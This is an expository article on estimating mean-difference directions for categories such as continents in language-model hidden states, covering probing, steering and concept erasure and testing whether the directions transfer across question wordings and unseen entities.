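# Mean-difference directions for categories in language models, and whether they carry over to other question wordings

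## Categories, hidden states and question wordings

A mean-difference direction is an estimate of how the numbers inside a language model change when one category replaces another. To get one for continents, a researcher runs the model on questions about several African countries and several Asian ones, records the numbers the model computes for each question, averages them within each continent and subtracts one average from the other. Researchers use such directions to detect which category a model is processing and to change its answers. They often fit the direction on a single wording of the question and a small set of examples, then assume it is the model's direction for that category in general, an assumption that can fail in several ways.

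### From the question to the hidden state

In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and told it to give only the continent's name. The software around the model first adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. A tokenizer then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token in a fixed table and passes these vectors through 36 layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer.

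Two operations happen inside a layer. Attention brings in information from the current position and the positions before it, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. Neither overwrites the old vector. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as a sum,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) the contribution of attention and m(ℓ) that of the feed-forward network. Contributions from many sources therefore pile up in one vector, which is part of the reason why anyone hopes to take them apart again with linear algebra.

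To produce an answer, the model takes the hidden state at the last position after the final layer, compares it with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. If the model answers correctly, "Africa" gets the highest probability. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the whole input, which consists of the question, the instruction and the formatting markers around them. In the set-up of Wei and colleagues, the last position holds one of these markers rather than the word "in" or the question mark.

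Geva and colleagues traced how an answer such as "Africa", which appears nowhere in the question, reaches the last position in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 factual queries per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and blocked attention from the last position to chosen words. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. They propose that early layers add many of the subject's attributes to the hidden state at the end of its name, the last position then takes in the relation that the question asks about, and attention finally extracts the matching attribute from the subject. This account fits about 70% of the predictions, and the layer numbers will not carry over to Qwen. But it explains why wording is a concern. The hidden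 state at the last token mixes what the question asks, which country it names and, increasingly, the answer, and it can also contain traces of the particular phrasing.

### Directions, probes and kinds of category

A hidden state in models of this kind has a few thousand numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a vector of length one in that space. A state's coordinate along the direction is their dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In two dimensions, for example, the state (3, 1) has the coordinate 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The aim is to sort African countries from Asian ones using one such coordinate, or a few.

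One can get a direction by subtracting averages or by training a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that learns from labelled hidden states how much weight to give each of their numbers. The probe's weights also form a vector that can be scaled to length one, so the two kinds of direction are easy to confuse. But the weights are chosen to predict the labels, not to measure the difference between the averages.

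All of these procedures require example questions. Researchers usually produce them by filling in a template, a fixed wording with a slot for the name of an entity such as a country. Wei and colleagues have three templates for the continent question: the one above, "On which continent is Kenya located?" and "What continent is Kenya in?" They built their reference for continent content using only the first wording and six countries (China, France, Kenya, Nigeria, Spain and Thailand), then ran their tests on the other two wordings. Any country outside the six is a held-out entity, and the other two templates are paraphrases of the first.

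Continent is a categorical attribute, meaning that it takes several values with no order. A binary attribute, such as whether a statement is true, has one difference of means and therefore one direction. A continuous attribute, such as latitude, can in principle also lie along a single direction, with the coordinate rising from south to north. Africa, Asia and Europe fit less naturally on a line, because a line would put one of them between the other two. A class mean is the average hidden state of the examples that share a value. The three continents' class means lie in a plane, so the category needs up to two coordinates. In general, K categories need up to K−1. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with several values, therefore distinguishes two versions of the method, one that returns a single direction and one that builds a subspace from the pairwise differences between class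 means. Most of the theory and many of the experiments concern binary concepts, so their results need checking before anyone applies them to continents.

### Directions that read and directions that steer

The idea that a concept might be a direction comes from older, simpler models that give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" lands very close to "Queen", and proposed that each relation between words has its own constant offset. The method also worked for geography. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is nearer to "Paris" than to any other word. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations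 in Vector Space*, made the test easier by leaving the question's own words out of the search for the nearest word. The regularity also depends on which questions are used. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% on early analogy questions but fell below 30% on a larger collection.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent features of their input as directions in their hidden states. The strong version covers every feature that a model uses, but there are counterexamples, such as days of the week and months of the year, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version covers only some features. Lee and colleagues object that it can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a feature that fails the test isn't one of those covered.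 They count 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and find that many cite the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it. They propose limiting every claim to one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs. The choice of feature alone can determine whether such a claim holds. In a model trained on the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%.

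Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three meanings of "linear". The first is that all pairs that differ only in the concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, differ by vectors along a common line. The second is measurement, where a linear probe can read the concept off the hidden state. The third is intervention, also called steering, where adding a vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. For the continent question, measurement means computing from the hidden state for Kenya that the country is in Africa, and steering means adding a vector to that hidden state so that the model answers "Asia".

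Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that reading and steering require different mathematical objects. If someone records the first number of every hidden state in units ten times smaller, that number grows tenfold. A displacement between two states, such as a mean difference, also grows tenfold in that entry, but a probe's weight for the entry must shrink tenfold to give the same reading. The displacement and the probe's weights are therefore different kinds of object, even though a computer may store both as a list of a few thousand numbers.

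Park and colleagues show that the two can nevertheless be matched if lengths and angles are measured with a special inner product (a rule for multiplying vectors) that makes independently variable concepts perpendicular. They estimate it from the vectors the model stores for its output vocabulary. In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, 26 of the 27 binary concepts they tried, including country-to-capital, showed a common direction. The exception was the relation of a thing to its parts. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most probable next word and moved "king" out of the top five. These results support the hypothesis, but the theory covers only binary concepts at the final layer. Some linear structure there follows from the model's design, because the log-odds of "Africa" against "Asia", if each is a single token, equal the dot product of the final hidden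 state with the difference between the two words' stored vectors. Researchers mostly look for category directions in the middle layers, such as layer 20 of 36, where no such identity holds.

### Four claims

Someone who fits a mean-difference direction for continents on one template and then uses it freely relies on four claims:

1. The category is linearly readable: some probe can recover the continent from the hidden states.
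2. The mean difference finds the right direction.
3. That direction still works under a new wording.
4. It still works for new entities.

In claims 2 to 4, "works" can refer to reading information from a hidden state or to steering the model's output, and success at one does not imply success at the other. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports medical questions on which a probe could decode the relevant information, but steering along a fixed direction did not correct the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which added vectors made models perform a task even though applying the models' own output step early to the hidden state did not reveal the answer.

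A small example shows how the first claim can be true and the second false. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, s + n and n. Here s is +1 for African countries and −1 for Asian ones, and n is something unrelated, perhaps how common the country's name is, which has the same average in both groups but varies far more than s. The class means differ only in the first number, so the mean difference points along the first axis. The coordinate along that axis is s + n, and most of its variation comes from n. Subtracting the second number from the first gives s exactly, and a good probe will learn to do this. For steering, however, the mean difference is the correct direction, because adding it changes only s, whereas adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), would also change n.

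Experiments on real models show both effects. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a probe that corrects the mean difference for the spread within each class beat the plain version by only 0.002 AUROC on 54 easy cases but by 0.117 on 22 hard ones. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The hard cases clustered in a few concepts, such as causation and authorization, where a trained probe read the hidden states easily. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested directions ranging from a spread-corrected probe to the plain mean difference in three models, while holding the disturbance of unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was either the mean difference itself or closer to it than the best direction for reading.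 The study covered only two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, both binary, but the right direction clearly depends on what it is used for.

A mean-difference direction that separates the continents well on one template, and stays the same when refitted on other questions with that wording, may still not carry over to other wordings. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built mean-difference directions for whether a prompt announces a test of the model or ordinary use. He ran ten models on identical task texts wrapped in 36 combinations of framings. Two directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular ones), while two directions from different framings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The framings in this experiment also define the two classes, so changing them changes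 more than paraphrasing the continent question would, since Kenya is in Africa however the question is worded. The 0.37 therefore doesn't predict the result for continents, but the experiment shows that more examples in one wording cannot reveal how much of a direction is specific to that wording.

A direction that works across wordings may still fail on new countries, because a small set of countries is very easy to separate. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always split six points into any two groups. If the six hidden states, once centred, are roughly perpendicular and of similar length, the mean difference will separate the groups too. It would then separate China and France from Kenya and Spain as cleanly as it separates Asia from Africa. Testing on paraphrases does not reveal this problem. If each country's name affects the hidden state similarly in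 all three templates, a direction that only records which of the six names occurred will pass every rewording test but give no information about Ghana or Vietnam. A useful check, which Noël adopts from earlier work on linear probes, is to shuffle the labels and fit again. If the shuffled version scores as well as the real one, the score is no evidence of a continent direction. The direct test is to apply the direction to a country that was not used in the fit.

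## How a class-mean difference is estimated

Fitting a mean-difference direction only requires averaging the hidden states in each class and subtracting one average from the other. The result depends on which hidden states the researcher chooses to record, and the researcher then has to judge how far to trust an average over a handful of countries.

### Choosing and averaging the states

Estimating a class-mean difference starts with choosing a layer and a token position. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used an experiment to make this choice. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", asked whether it was TRUE or FALSE, and replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from a run on "The city of Toronto is in Canada". Replacing states in three places moved the answer towards TRUE: at the city's name, at the end of the statement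 and its full stop, and at a later point where the states already encoded the answer. They chose the full stop, at layer 15, because they suspected that the states there represent whether the whole statement is true. When they used the statement's last word instead, the largest differences between states sometimes reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

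Directions also change from layer to layer. For *Geometric Evolution Maps*, James Henry refitted the mean difference for 17 binary concepts at every layer of 29 models. He divided each model's layers into stretches around the peaks in class separation, and the directions at the start and end of a stretch had an average cosine of only 0.285. Two fits at the same layer, each on half of the examples, had a cosine of about 0.97 in seven of the eight models he checked. The 0.285 depends partly on how finely he divided the layers, since shorter stretches leave less room for rotation, but a direction fitted at layer 10 still can't be assumed to hold at layer 20. The choice of layer may matter less if the direction is refitted at each one. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer at 44% of each model's depth in advance, and when they later tested ten depths, none had an average AUROC more than 0.004 higher.

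With the layer and position settled, the researcher runs the model on n₁ examples of one class and n₀ of the other, and averages the hidden states h within each class:

μ₁ = (1/n₁) Σ h over class 1,  μ₀ = (1/n₀) Σ h over class 0.

The mean difference is δ = μ₁ − μ₀, and dividing it by its length ‖δ‖ gives the mean-difference direction u. To classify a new state h, one compares its coordinate u · h with a threshold, usually halfway between the coordinates of the two class means.

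Some researchers subtract the overall mean μ instead of another class mean. If μ weights every example equally and class k makes up a share π_k of the examples, then

μ_k − μ = (1 − π_k)(μ_k − μ_rest),

where μ_rest is the mean of everything outside class k. "Africa minus the average" therefore points the same way as "Africa minus the rest", and only the length differs. But the rest is whatever the researcher put there. With twenty European countries and two Asian ones in the fit, the result is largely a contrast between Africa and Europe.

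For many binary concepts, the examples come in pairs, such as two sentences that differ only in sentiment. The difference between the class means equals the average difference within pairs, so whatever the two sentences in a pair share cancels out. Countries can't be paired this way by continent, because no Asian country matches Kenya in everything except its continent. The peculiarities of each country's name therefore remain in the class mean, and their effect shrinks only as the average includes more countries.

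Paired data also allow another estimate, the leading principal component of the differences within pairs, or the direction along which those differences have the largest average squared length. Henry compared it with the mean difference in 102 combinations of six models and 17 concepts. The mean difference scored higher by 0.0071 AUROC at one of the two layers tested and by 0.0045 at the other. The gap grew to 0.139 where the two directions had a cosine below 0.90. It did not shrink as the number of training pairs increased from 10 to 200, which suggests a systematic error in the principal component rather than a shortage of data. The comparison provides little evidence about data without pairs.

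### More than two classes

With K classes there is no single difference to take. The researcher computes the K class means, subtracts the overall mean from each, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix M. This matrix has K rows and as many columns as the hidden state has numbers. A singular value decomposition then writes it as

M = U S Vᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of hidden states. The diagonal of S holds the singular values, which measure how far the centred class means spread along each of these vectors. The class means do not differ along columns with a singular value of zero, so the researcher drops those columns and keeps the remaining r, written V_r.

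At most K − 1 axes remain because the centred means, weighted by class size, sum to zero, so any one of them follows from the others. The kept axes span the category subspace, and P = V_r V_rᵀ projects onto it. Multiplying a centred state h − μ by V_rᵀ gives its r coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying it by P gives its component in the subspace.

Suppose that hidden states have three numbers and that the centred means are (2, 0, 0) for Africa, (−1, 1, 0) for Asia and (−1, −1, 0) for Europe, with equal numbers of countries. The matrix of these means has singular values √6, √2 and 0. The first axis separates Africa from the other two continents, the second separates Asia from Europe, and the third is dropped because its singular value is 0. A centred state (1.8, 0.3, 5) therefore has the coordinates (1.8, 0.3), which are closest to the African mean. The 5 does not affect this result,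 although it is the largest number in the state.

Differences between the means of K classes almost always span K − 1 dimensions, even when the labels are random, because averages over a few examples differ by chance. Finding K − 1 dimensions is therefore not evidence that the model arranges the category in that many dimensions. The singular values have to exceed those from shuffled labels before the axes can be interpreted.

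### What equal class means imply

The class averages determine whether a linear predictor can use hidden states to predict the class at all, even though an average is a crude summary of points in thousands of dimensions. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved this in *LEACE*, which introduces a method for erasing a concept from hidden states.

Their theorem concerns affine predictors, which multiply the hidden state h by a weight matrix W and add a constant vector b, giving the prediction Wh + b. A constant predictor has W = 0, so it ignores the state. If all class means are equal, no affine predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant one, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, including squared error and the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises. Conversely, if no affine predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant one under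 any such loss, the class means must be equal.

One half of the proof shows that when all classes have the same mean, a constant predictor does at least as well as any affine predictor under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average prediction. Because the predictor is affine, that average prediction is its prediction at the class mean, which is the same for every class. Always predicting that value therefore gives an average loss no higher than the affine predictor's.

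For the other half, Belrose and colleagues start from the best constant predictor and examine the slope of the cross-entropy loss as the weights move away from zero. For two classes this slope is proportional to δ, so it is zero only when the means are equal. Logistic regression that starts from the best constant predictor therefore takes its first step exactly along the mean difference, and only later steps move the weights away from that direction.

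A further theorem covers edits that replace every state h with Ah + c. After such an edit, no affine predictor can do better than a constant one if and only if A sends every centred class mean to zero. With two classes, both centred means are multiples of δ, so the condition becomes Aδ = 0. The edit must therefore remove the direction δ, and it need not remove anything else. Deleting a trained probe's direction usually doesn't meet this condition, because unless the probe is parallel to δ, part of the mean difference remains and a new probe can find it.

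With K classes, the edit removes at most K − 1 dimensions. In *LEACE*, erasing 18 parts of speech from one layer of BERT, an older language model, removed 17 dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions it uses, removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds. Even then, a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

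The guarantee covers only linear predictors. A non-linear predictor, such as the later layers of the model itself, can still distinguish two classes that have the same mean but different spreads. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution of states used to compute the means. If a researcher deletes the Africa–Asia difference measured under one wording, the class means under another wording become equal only if their difference lies along the same line.

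### Correcting for the spread within classes

The theorem shows that δ is the right direction to remove. It doesn't make δ the best direction to read. For that purpose the spread of states within each class matters too, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes it into account. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the state varies around its class mean and how the numbers vary together. LDA uses the direction

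w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Multiplying the mean difference δ by the inverse within-class covariance Σ⁻¹ shrinks the parts of δ along which members of the same class vary widely. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no score based on the hidden state has a higher AUROC than the projection onto Σ⁻¹δ.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Hidden states have two entries, the classes are equally common and normally distributed, the mean difference is δ = (2, 4), and Σ = diag(1, 16). The second entry thus has the larger difference between the classes, but its standard deviation is 4 against 1 for the first. With the threshold halfway between the means, a direction w classifies correctly with probability

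Φ( w · δ / (2 √(wᵀΣw)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Along the mean difference, w · δ = 20 and wᵀΣw = 260, so the accuracy is Φ(0.62), about 73%. The corrected direction is Σ⁻¹δ = (2, 0.25). It gives w · δ = 5 and wᵀΣw = 5, hence Φ(1.12), about 87%. Reading the first entry alone would already reach 84%, so the plain mean difference does worse here than ignoring the entry in which the classes differ most. The two directions are 56 degrees apart.

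The corrected direction also has a part in deletion. The simplest way to delete δ is to subtract the state's component along it at a right angle. Belrose and colleagues show that this generally changes the states more than necessary. For two classes, their edit with the smallest average change reduces to

h′ = h − δ · [w · (h − μ)] / (w · δ).

The state still moves only along the mean difference, but the LDA direction determines how far. In the illustration, a state that is average in its first entry and 4 above average in its second has an ordinary deviation, which is weak evidence of its class. The right-angled deletion moves this state by 3.6 units, while the deletion that uses the LDA direction moves it by 0.9.

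This difference can be large in a real model. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and measured how well the model still predicted text. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with their method, and to 3.24 with a method that also equalises the class means but ignores correlations between features. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. An estimate of how much a model relies on a category therefore depends on the deletion method, even when the methods delete the same category subspace.

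Logistic regression finds its direction by adjusting the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark proved that with unlimited data and equal covariances, this gives the LDA direction. As in the earlier example with s and n, its direction differs from the mean difference because the weights cancel an unrelated feature. That feature had the same average in both classes. If the averages differ, perhaps because the African countries in the fitting data have rarer names than the Asian ones, the mean difference also includes the unrelated feature.

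In practice Σ is hard to use. It has a row and a column for each of several thousand dimensions, and with fewer examples than dimensions it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix I, as is usual in regularised discriminant analysis:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ.

When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and w_λ points almost exactly along the mean difference δ. With few examples, as λ approaches zero, the direction of w_λ approaches that of the part of δ perpendicular to every within-class deviation in the sample. In that limit, all fitting examples of a class have exactly the same coordinate along this direction. Almost any labels would produce this apparently perfect separation, so the score on the fitting set is worthless as evidence.

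Henry measured how much the correction helps on held-out data, using the same 102 combinations of models and concepts. For each combination, he fitted the estimators on 400 sentences and tested them on 100, keeping both members of a pair on the same side of the split so that no estimator was tested on a near-copy of a training sentence. Logistic regression averaged 0.998 AUROC, LDA 0.997 and the mean difference 0.965. The median gain from logistic regression over the mean difference was 0.008, much smaller than the gap between their averages, because logistic regression, like LDA, helped mainly in the 22 cases where the mean difference scored below 0.95.

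Besides causation and authorization, the hard concepts included deception and threat severity, and logistic regression also detected threat severity well. Human raters found that only about 63% of the causation and deception pairs contrasted the concept with its absence as intended, because many of the supposedly neutral sentences expressed the opposite. That affects what the labels mean, but it doesn't explain why logistic regression could separate them and the mean difference could not. Language models generated all the sentences, and the random choice of pairs was not recorded, so a rerun would give slightly different numbers. The difference between the two estimators is a reason to fit both for continents. A large gap in their performance would indicate that within-class spread is preventing the mean difference from detecting the category.

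### How many examples the average needs

All of this treats δ as known. A researcher has only an estimate, d = δ + ε, where ε is the error from averaging a limited number of examples. If the examples are independent and both classes have covariance Σ, the expected squared length of the error is

E‖ε‖² = tr Σ · (1/n₁ + 1/n₀).

The trace tr Σ is the sum of the within-class variances over all dimensions. In a space with many dimensions, a random error spread over most of them is nearly perpendicular to δ. The squared length of d is then about ‖δ‖² + E‖ε‖², while its component along δ is still about ‖δ‖. Dividing the component by the length gives the expected cosine between the estimated and the true direction:

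cos(d, δ) ≈ ‖δ‖ / √( ‖δ‖² + tr Σ (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) ).

The table shows this for the invented values ‖δ‖ = 10 and tr Σ = 400. The third column gives the expected cosine between two estimates from separate samples, which is the square of the cosine between one estimate and the true direction because both estimates contain errors. The last column gives the fraction of the true difference's length that remains after orthogonally projecting out the estimated direction.

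| Entities per class | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two separate estimates | True difference left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 14% |

The six-country fit by Wei and colleagues used two entities per class. With the values in the illustration, an estimate from that many entities would be about 22 long, although the true difference is only 10 long, and error would make up four fifths of its squared length. The estimate would still be about 20 long if the classes did not differ at all, so the size of a mean difference on the fitting examples is poor evidence that the model represents the category. Few continents have fifty countries to sample, let alone four hundred, so a precise estimate may require cities or other places.

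The n in the formula counts independent examples, and three wordings of a question about Kenya are not three independent examples of an African country. Suppose that 300 of the 400 units of variance come from differences between countries and the other 100 from differences in wording. With two countries per class, using three wordings for each country instead of one reduces only the wording variance and raises the expected cosine from 0.45 to 0.48. Doubling the number of countries instead, with one wording each, would raise it to 0.58.

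A poor estimate of the direction can still classify well, so high accuracy on held-out countries does not show that the estimate is accurate. If the variance of 400 is spread evenly over 2,000 dimensions, the standard deviation along any one direction is only about 0.45. Along the direction estimated from two entities per class, the true class means are 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 units apart, or ten standard deviations, so the estimate would sort new countries almost perfectly. But steering by adding the estimated difference to a state would add about 20 units of error along with the 10 units of true difference. Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, which makes classification harder than in this example.

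A better check is to split the entities into two halves, fit a direction on each and take the cosine between the two directions. The square root of that cosine estimates the cosine between each half's direction and the true one. Henry found an agreement of about 0.97 between halves in seven models, which implies a cosine of 0.98 with the true direction. The eighth, Gemma-2-2B, reached only 0.76, which implies 0.87. He models agreement as 1/(1 + c/n), where n is the number of pairs, the same formula as in the table's third column. The constant c was 3.3 for GPT-2 and about 49 for Gemma-2-2B, while the invented values above correspond to 8. With these constants, an agreement of 0.95 takes about 63 pairs in GPT-2 and more than 900 in Gemma-2-2B, though the Gemma figure is an extrapolation.

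In GPT-2, removing the single estimated direction lowered a probe's held-out score from 0.995 to 0.64. In Gemma-2-2B, the same removal left the score unchanged at 0.95. Henry first suspected the model's architecture but now attributes the Gemma result to an estimate based on too few pairs. The low agreement between the halves is consistent with this explanation, but he has not rerun the experiment with enough pairs to confirm it. A researcher who looked only at the Gemma result might instead conclude that the model does not store the concept along a line.

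### Reading and steering with the same estimate

Marks and Tegmark tested how well directions estimated by different methods change a model's output. They fitted the directions on statements that place cities in countries, then added them to hidden states while LLaMA-2 judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means the model accepts a false statement as confidently as a true one, or rejects a true statement as confidently as a false one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and 0.19, although the two directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, most of the advantage disappeared. The mean difference scored 0.58 and 0.89, and logistic regression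 scored 0.55 and 0.99.

Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from how far each direction shifted the activations. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it moved the average false statement to the average true one. For the mean difference, the added vector is δ itself. For any other direction, it is only as long as δ's component along that direction, which is always shorter than δ. The logistic-regression direction therefore differed from the mean difference in angle and also produced a smaller shift.

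Sadeghi and Becker avoid this confound by holding constant the disturbance of unrelated text, which they measured as the change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 sentences. They compared 13 members of the family w_λ plus the mean difference itself in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness they used answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and for sentiment they used 2,000 Yelp reviews.

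Reading worked best when λ was near the average within-class variance per dimension (τ). At that setting, the held-out AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. This gap is much wider than the one Henry found. His sentences came in closely matched pairs, which probably left less unrelated variation within each class, but the models, layers and concepts also differed. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times τ, which brings the direction much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as far as the mean difference did.

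A simple calculation, which assumes that only the part of the push along δ affects the answer, explains much of this. The directions that read best had a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with δ, and the limit on disturbance allowed a push along them only 1.3–1.5 times as hard, too little to make up for the angle. The calculation placed the best steering directions correctly in all six combinations of model and concept. It underestimated the effects in Gemma and for some sentiment directions, so other parts of the push must contribute there.

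The sentiment results also depended on the texts used. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted the directions on longer passages from the reviews and steered on short openings followed by "Overall, the experience was", an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference. When they fitted and steered on the same texts, this advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. In every case, the best reading direction was still further from the mean difference than the best steering direction was.

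Reading and steering also differed in how well they carried over to another model. Sadeghi and Becker linked the hidden states of each pair of models by a linear map fitted on neutral text. A reading direction transferred through this map kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC. The mean difference kept 44–93% of the target's steering effect and did worse than the reading direction in 11 of 12 cases. The cases share three models, and the map fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so part of the loss may come from the map. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a starker contrast between detection and steering in Gemma-2-2B. A mean difference perfectly separated questions about real and invented entities, but adding it made the model refuse less often. They tested this on only one small model and give no effect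 size.

For truthfulness, the matched test dropped an instruction from the steering prompt and replaced the space between question and answer with a line break. In Gemma, these changes reduced the mean difference's steering effect from 0.56 to 0.19, measured as the change in the log-probability margin between the true answer and the best false one. Reading performance barely changed, and the best AUROC was 0.968 in both versions.

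## When a direction fitted on one wording should work on another

Small changes to a prompt, like those in Sadeghi and Becker's matched test, can weaken a direction's effect. To predict when a new wording will do this, we can split each hidden state into a part that depends on the entity, a part that depends on the template, and a remainder that depends on the combination of the two. If the remainder is zero, the mean difference is the same under every template, and only the threshold for reading it has to change.

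### The additive model

Let h(e, t) be the hidden state for entity e under template t, at a fixed layer and token position. It can always be written as

h(e, t) = m + a(e) + b(t) + c(e, t).

Here m is the average state over all entities and templates. The entity part a(e) is the entity's average state across templates, minus m. The template part b(t) is the average state under that template across entities, minus m. The interaction c(e, t) is whatever remains, so the equation always holds. Statisticians call this a functional ANOVA decomposition, and *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) applies it to the last-token states of language models. The additive model is the further claim that the interaction is zero.

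Averaging over the entities in class k gives the class mean under template t:

μ_k(t) = m + ā_k + b(t) + c̄_k(t),

where a bar marks an average over the class. The mean difference between classes 1 and 0 is then

δ(t) = (ā₁ − ā₀) + (c̄₁(t) − c̄₀(t)).

The template part cancels because both classes use the same template. Without an interaction, the second bracket is zero and δ is the same for every template. Even if individual countries respond differently to a wording, δ stays the same as long as these responses average to the same vector in both classes. They then only add to the spread of the states.

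The cancellation fails if a researcher asks about African countries in one template and Asian countries in another. The mean difference then also contains b(t₁) − b(t₂), which depends only on the templates.

If the additive model holds, the states for Kenya and Japan under two templates form a parallelogram. The "King" and "Queen" analogies require the same condition. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) shows that linear analogies hold exactly when the pairwise interactions are zero.

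### When only the threshold moves

Suppose that along a direction fitted on one template, African countries have a mean coordinate of +2 and Asian countries −2, and every country lies less than 1 unit from its class mean. A threshold at 0 classifies all of them correctly. A second template adds 3 to every coordinate. The class means are now +5 and +1, and every coordinate is above 0, so the old threshold labels every country African. With equal numbers from the two continents, accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level. But each African country still has a higher coordinate than each Asian one, so the AUROC is still 1. Subtracting the new average of 3 (recentring) returns the class means to +2 and −2 and restores full accuracy.

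Recentring needs no labels, but it needs the same mix of classes. If 90% of the new countries are African, the new average is 4.6 rather than 3. The African class mean then lands at +0.4, and some African countries can fall below the threshold. It is safer to run the same countries through both templates and average the change. Under the additive model every country moves by the same vector, so one country would be enough. In a real model the interaction is unlikely to be exactly zero, so it is better to use several.

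Steering uses no threshold, and adding δ moves a state by the same amount wherever it starts, although later layers are not linear and may respond differently under the second template. The change of template affects deletion slightly. Setting every coordinate to the old average of 0 still makes the class means equal, but it also removes the 3 units that the template contributed, so the edit changes more than the category.

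A threshold shift of this kind appears in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), where directions for moral concepts were fitted on declarative sentences and tested on narrative dilemmas. Thresholds set on the declarative sentences failed on the dilemmas. But when each moral text was compared only with a paired neutral text, both probe and mean-difference directions gave the moral text the higher coordinate in over 90% of pairs on average. This is an easier test than ranking unrelated texts, because whatever the paired texts share cancels out. Still, a researcher who looked only at accuracy at the old thresholds would have wrongly concluded that the directions did not transfer.

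### Rotation

If the average interaction differs between the classes, δ changes with the template. A change along δ only makes it longer or shorter, but a change at an angle to δ turns it. Let u be the old direction, δ′ the mean difference under the new template and θ the angle between them. The separation of the class means along u is

u · δ′ = ‖δ′‖ cos θ.

If the new class means are 4 units apart and the direction between them has rotated by 60°, they are only 2 units apart along the old direction. At 90° they are not separated along it at all. Recentring does not help, because it moves both classes together. Beyond 90° the order reverses, and Asian countries score higher than African ones along the old direction. Such rotation occurs in real models, for instance in truth directions when an instruction changes.

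*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies the same calculation to probes that are trained to detect unsafe prompts in one model and then used on its successor. It measures separation as d′, the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation within a class. The share of separation kept is the old probe's d′ divided by the d′ of a probe trained on the new model's states. If the two classes are round Gaussian clouds and the new states differ from the old ones only by a rotation, this share is cos θ.

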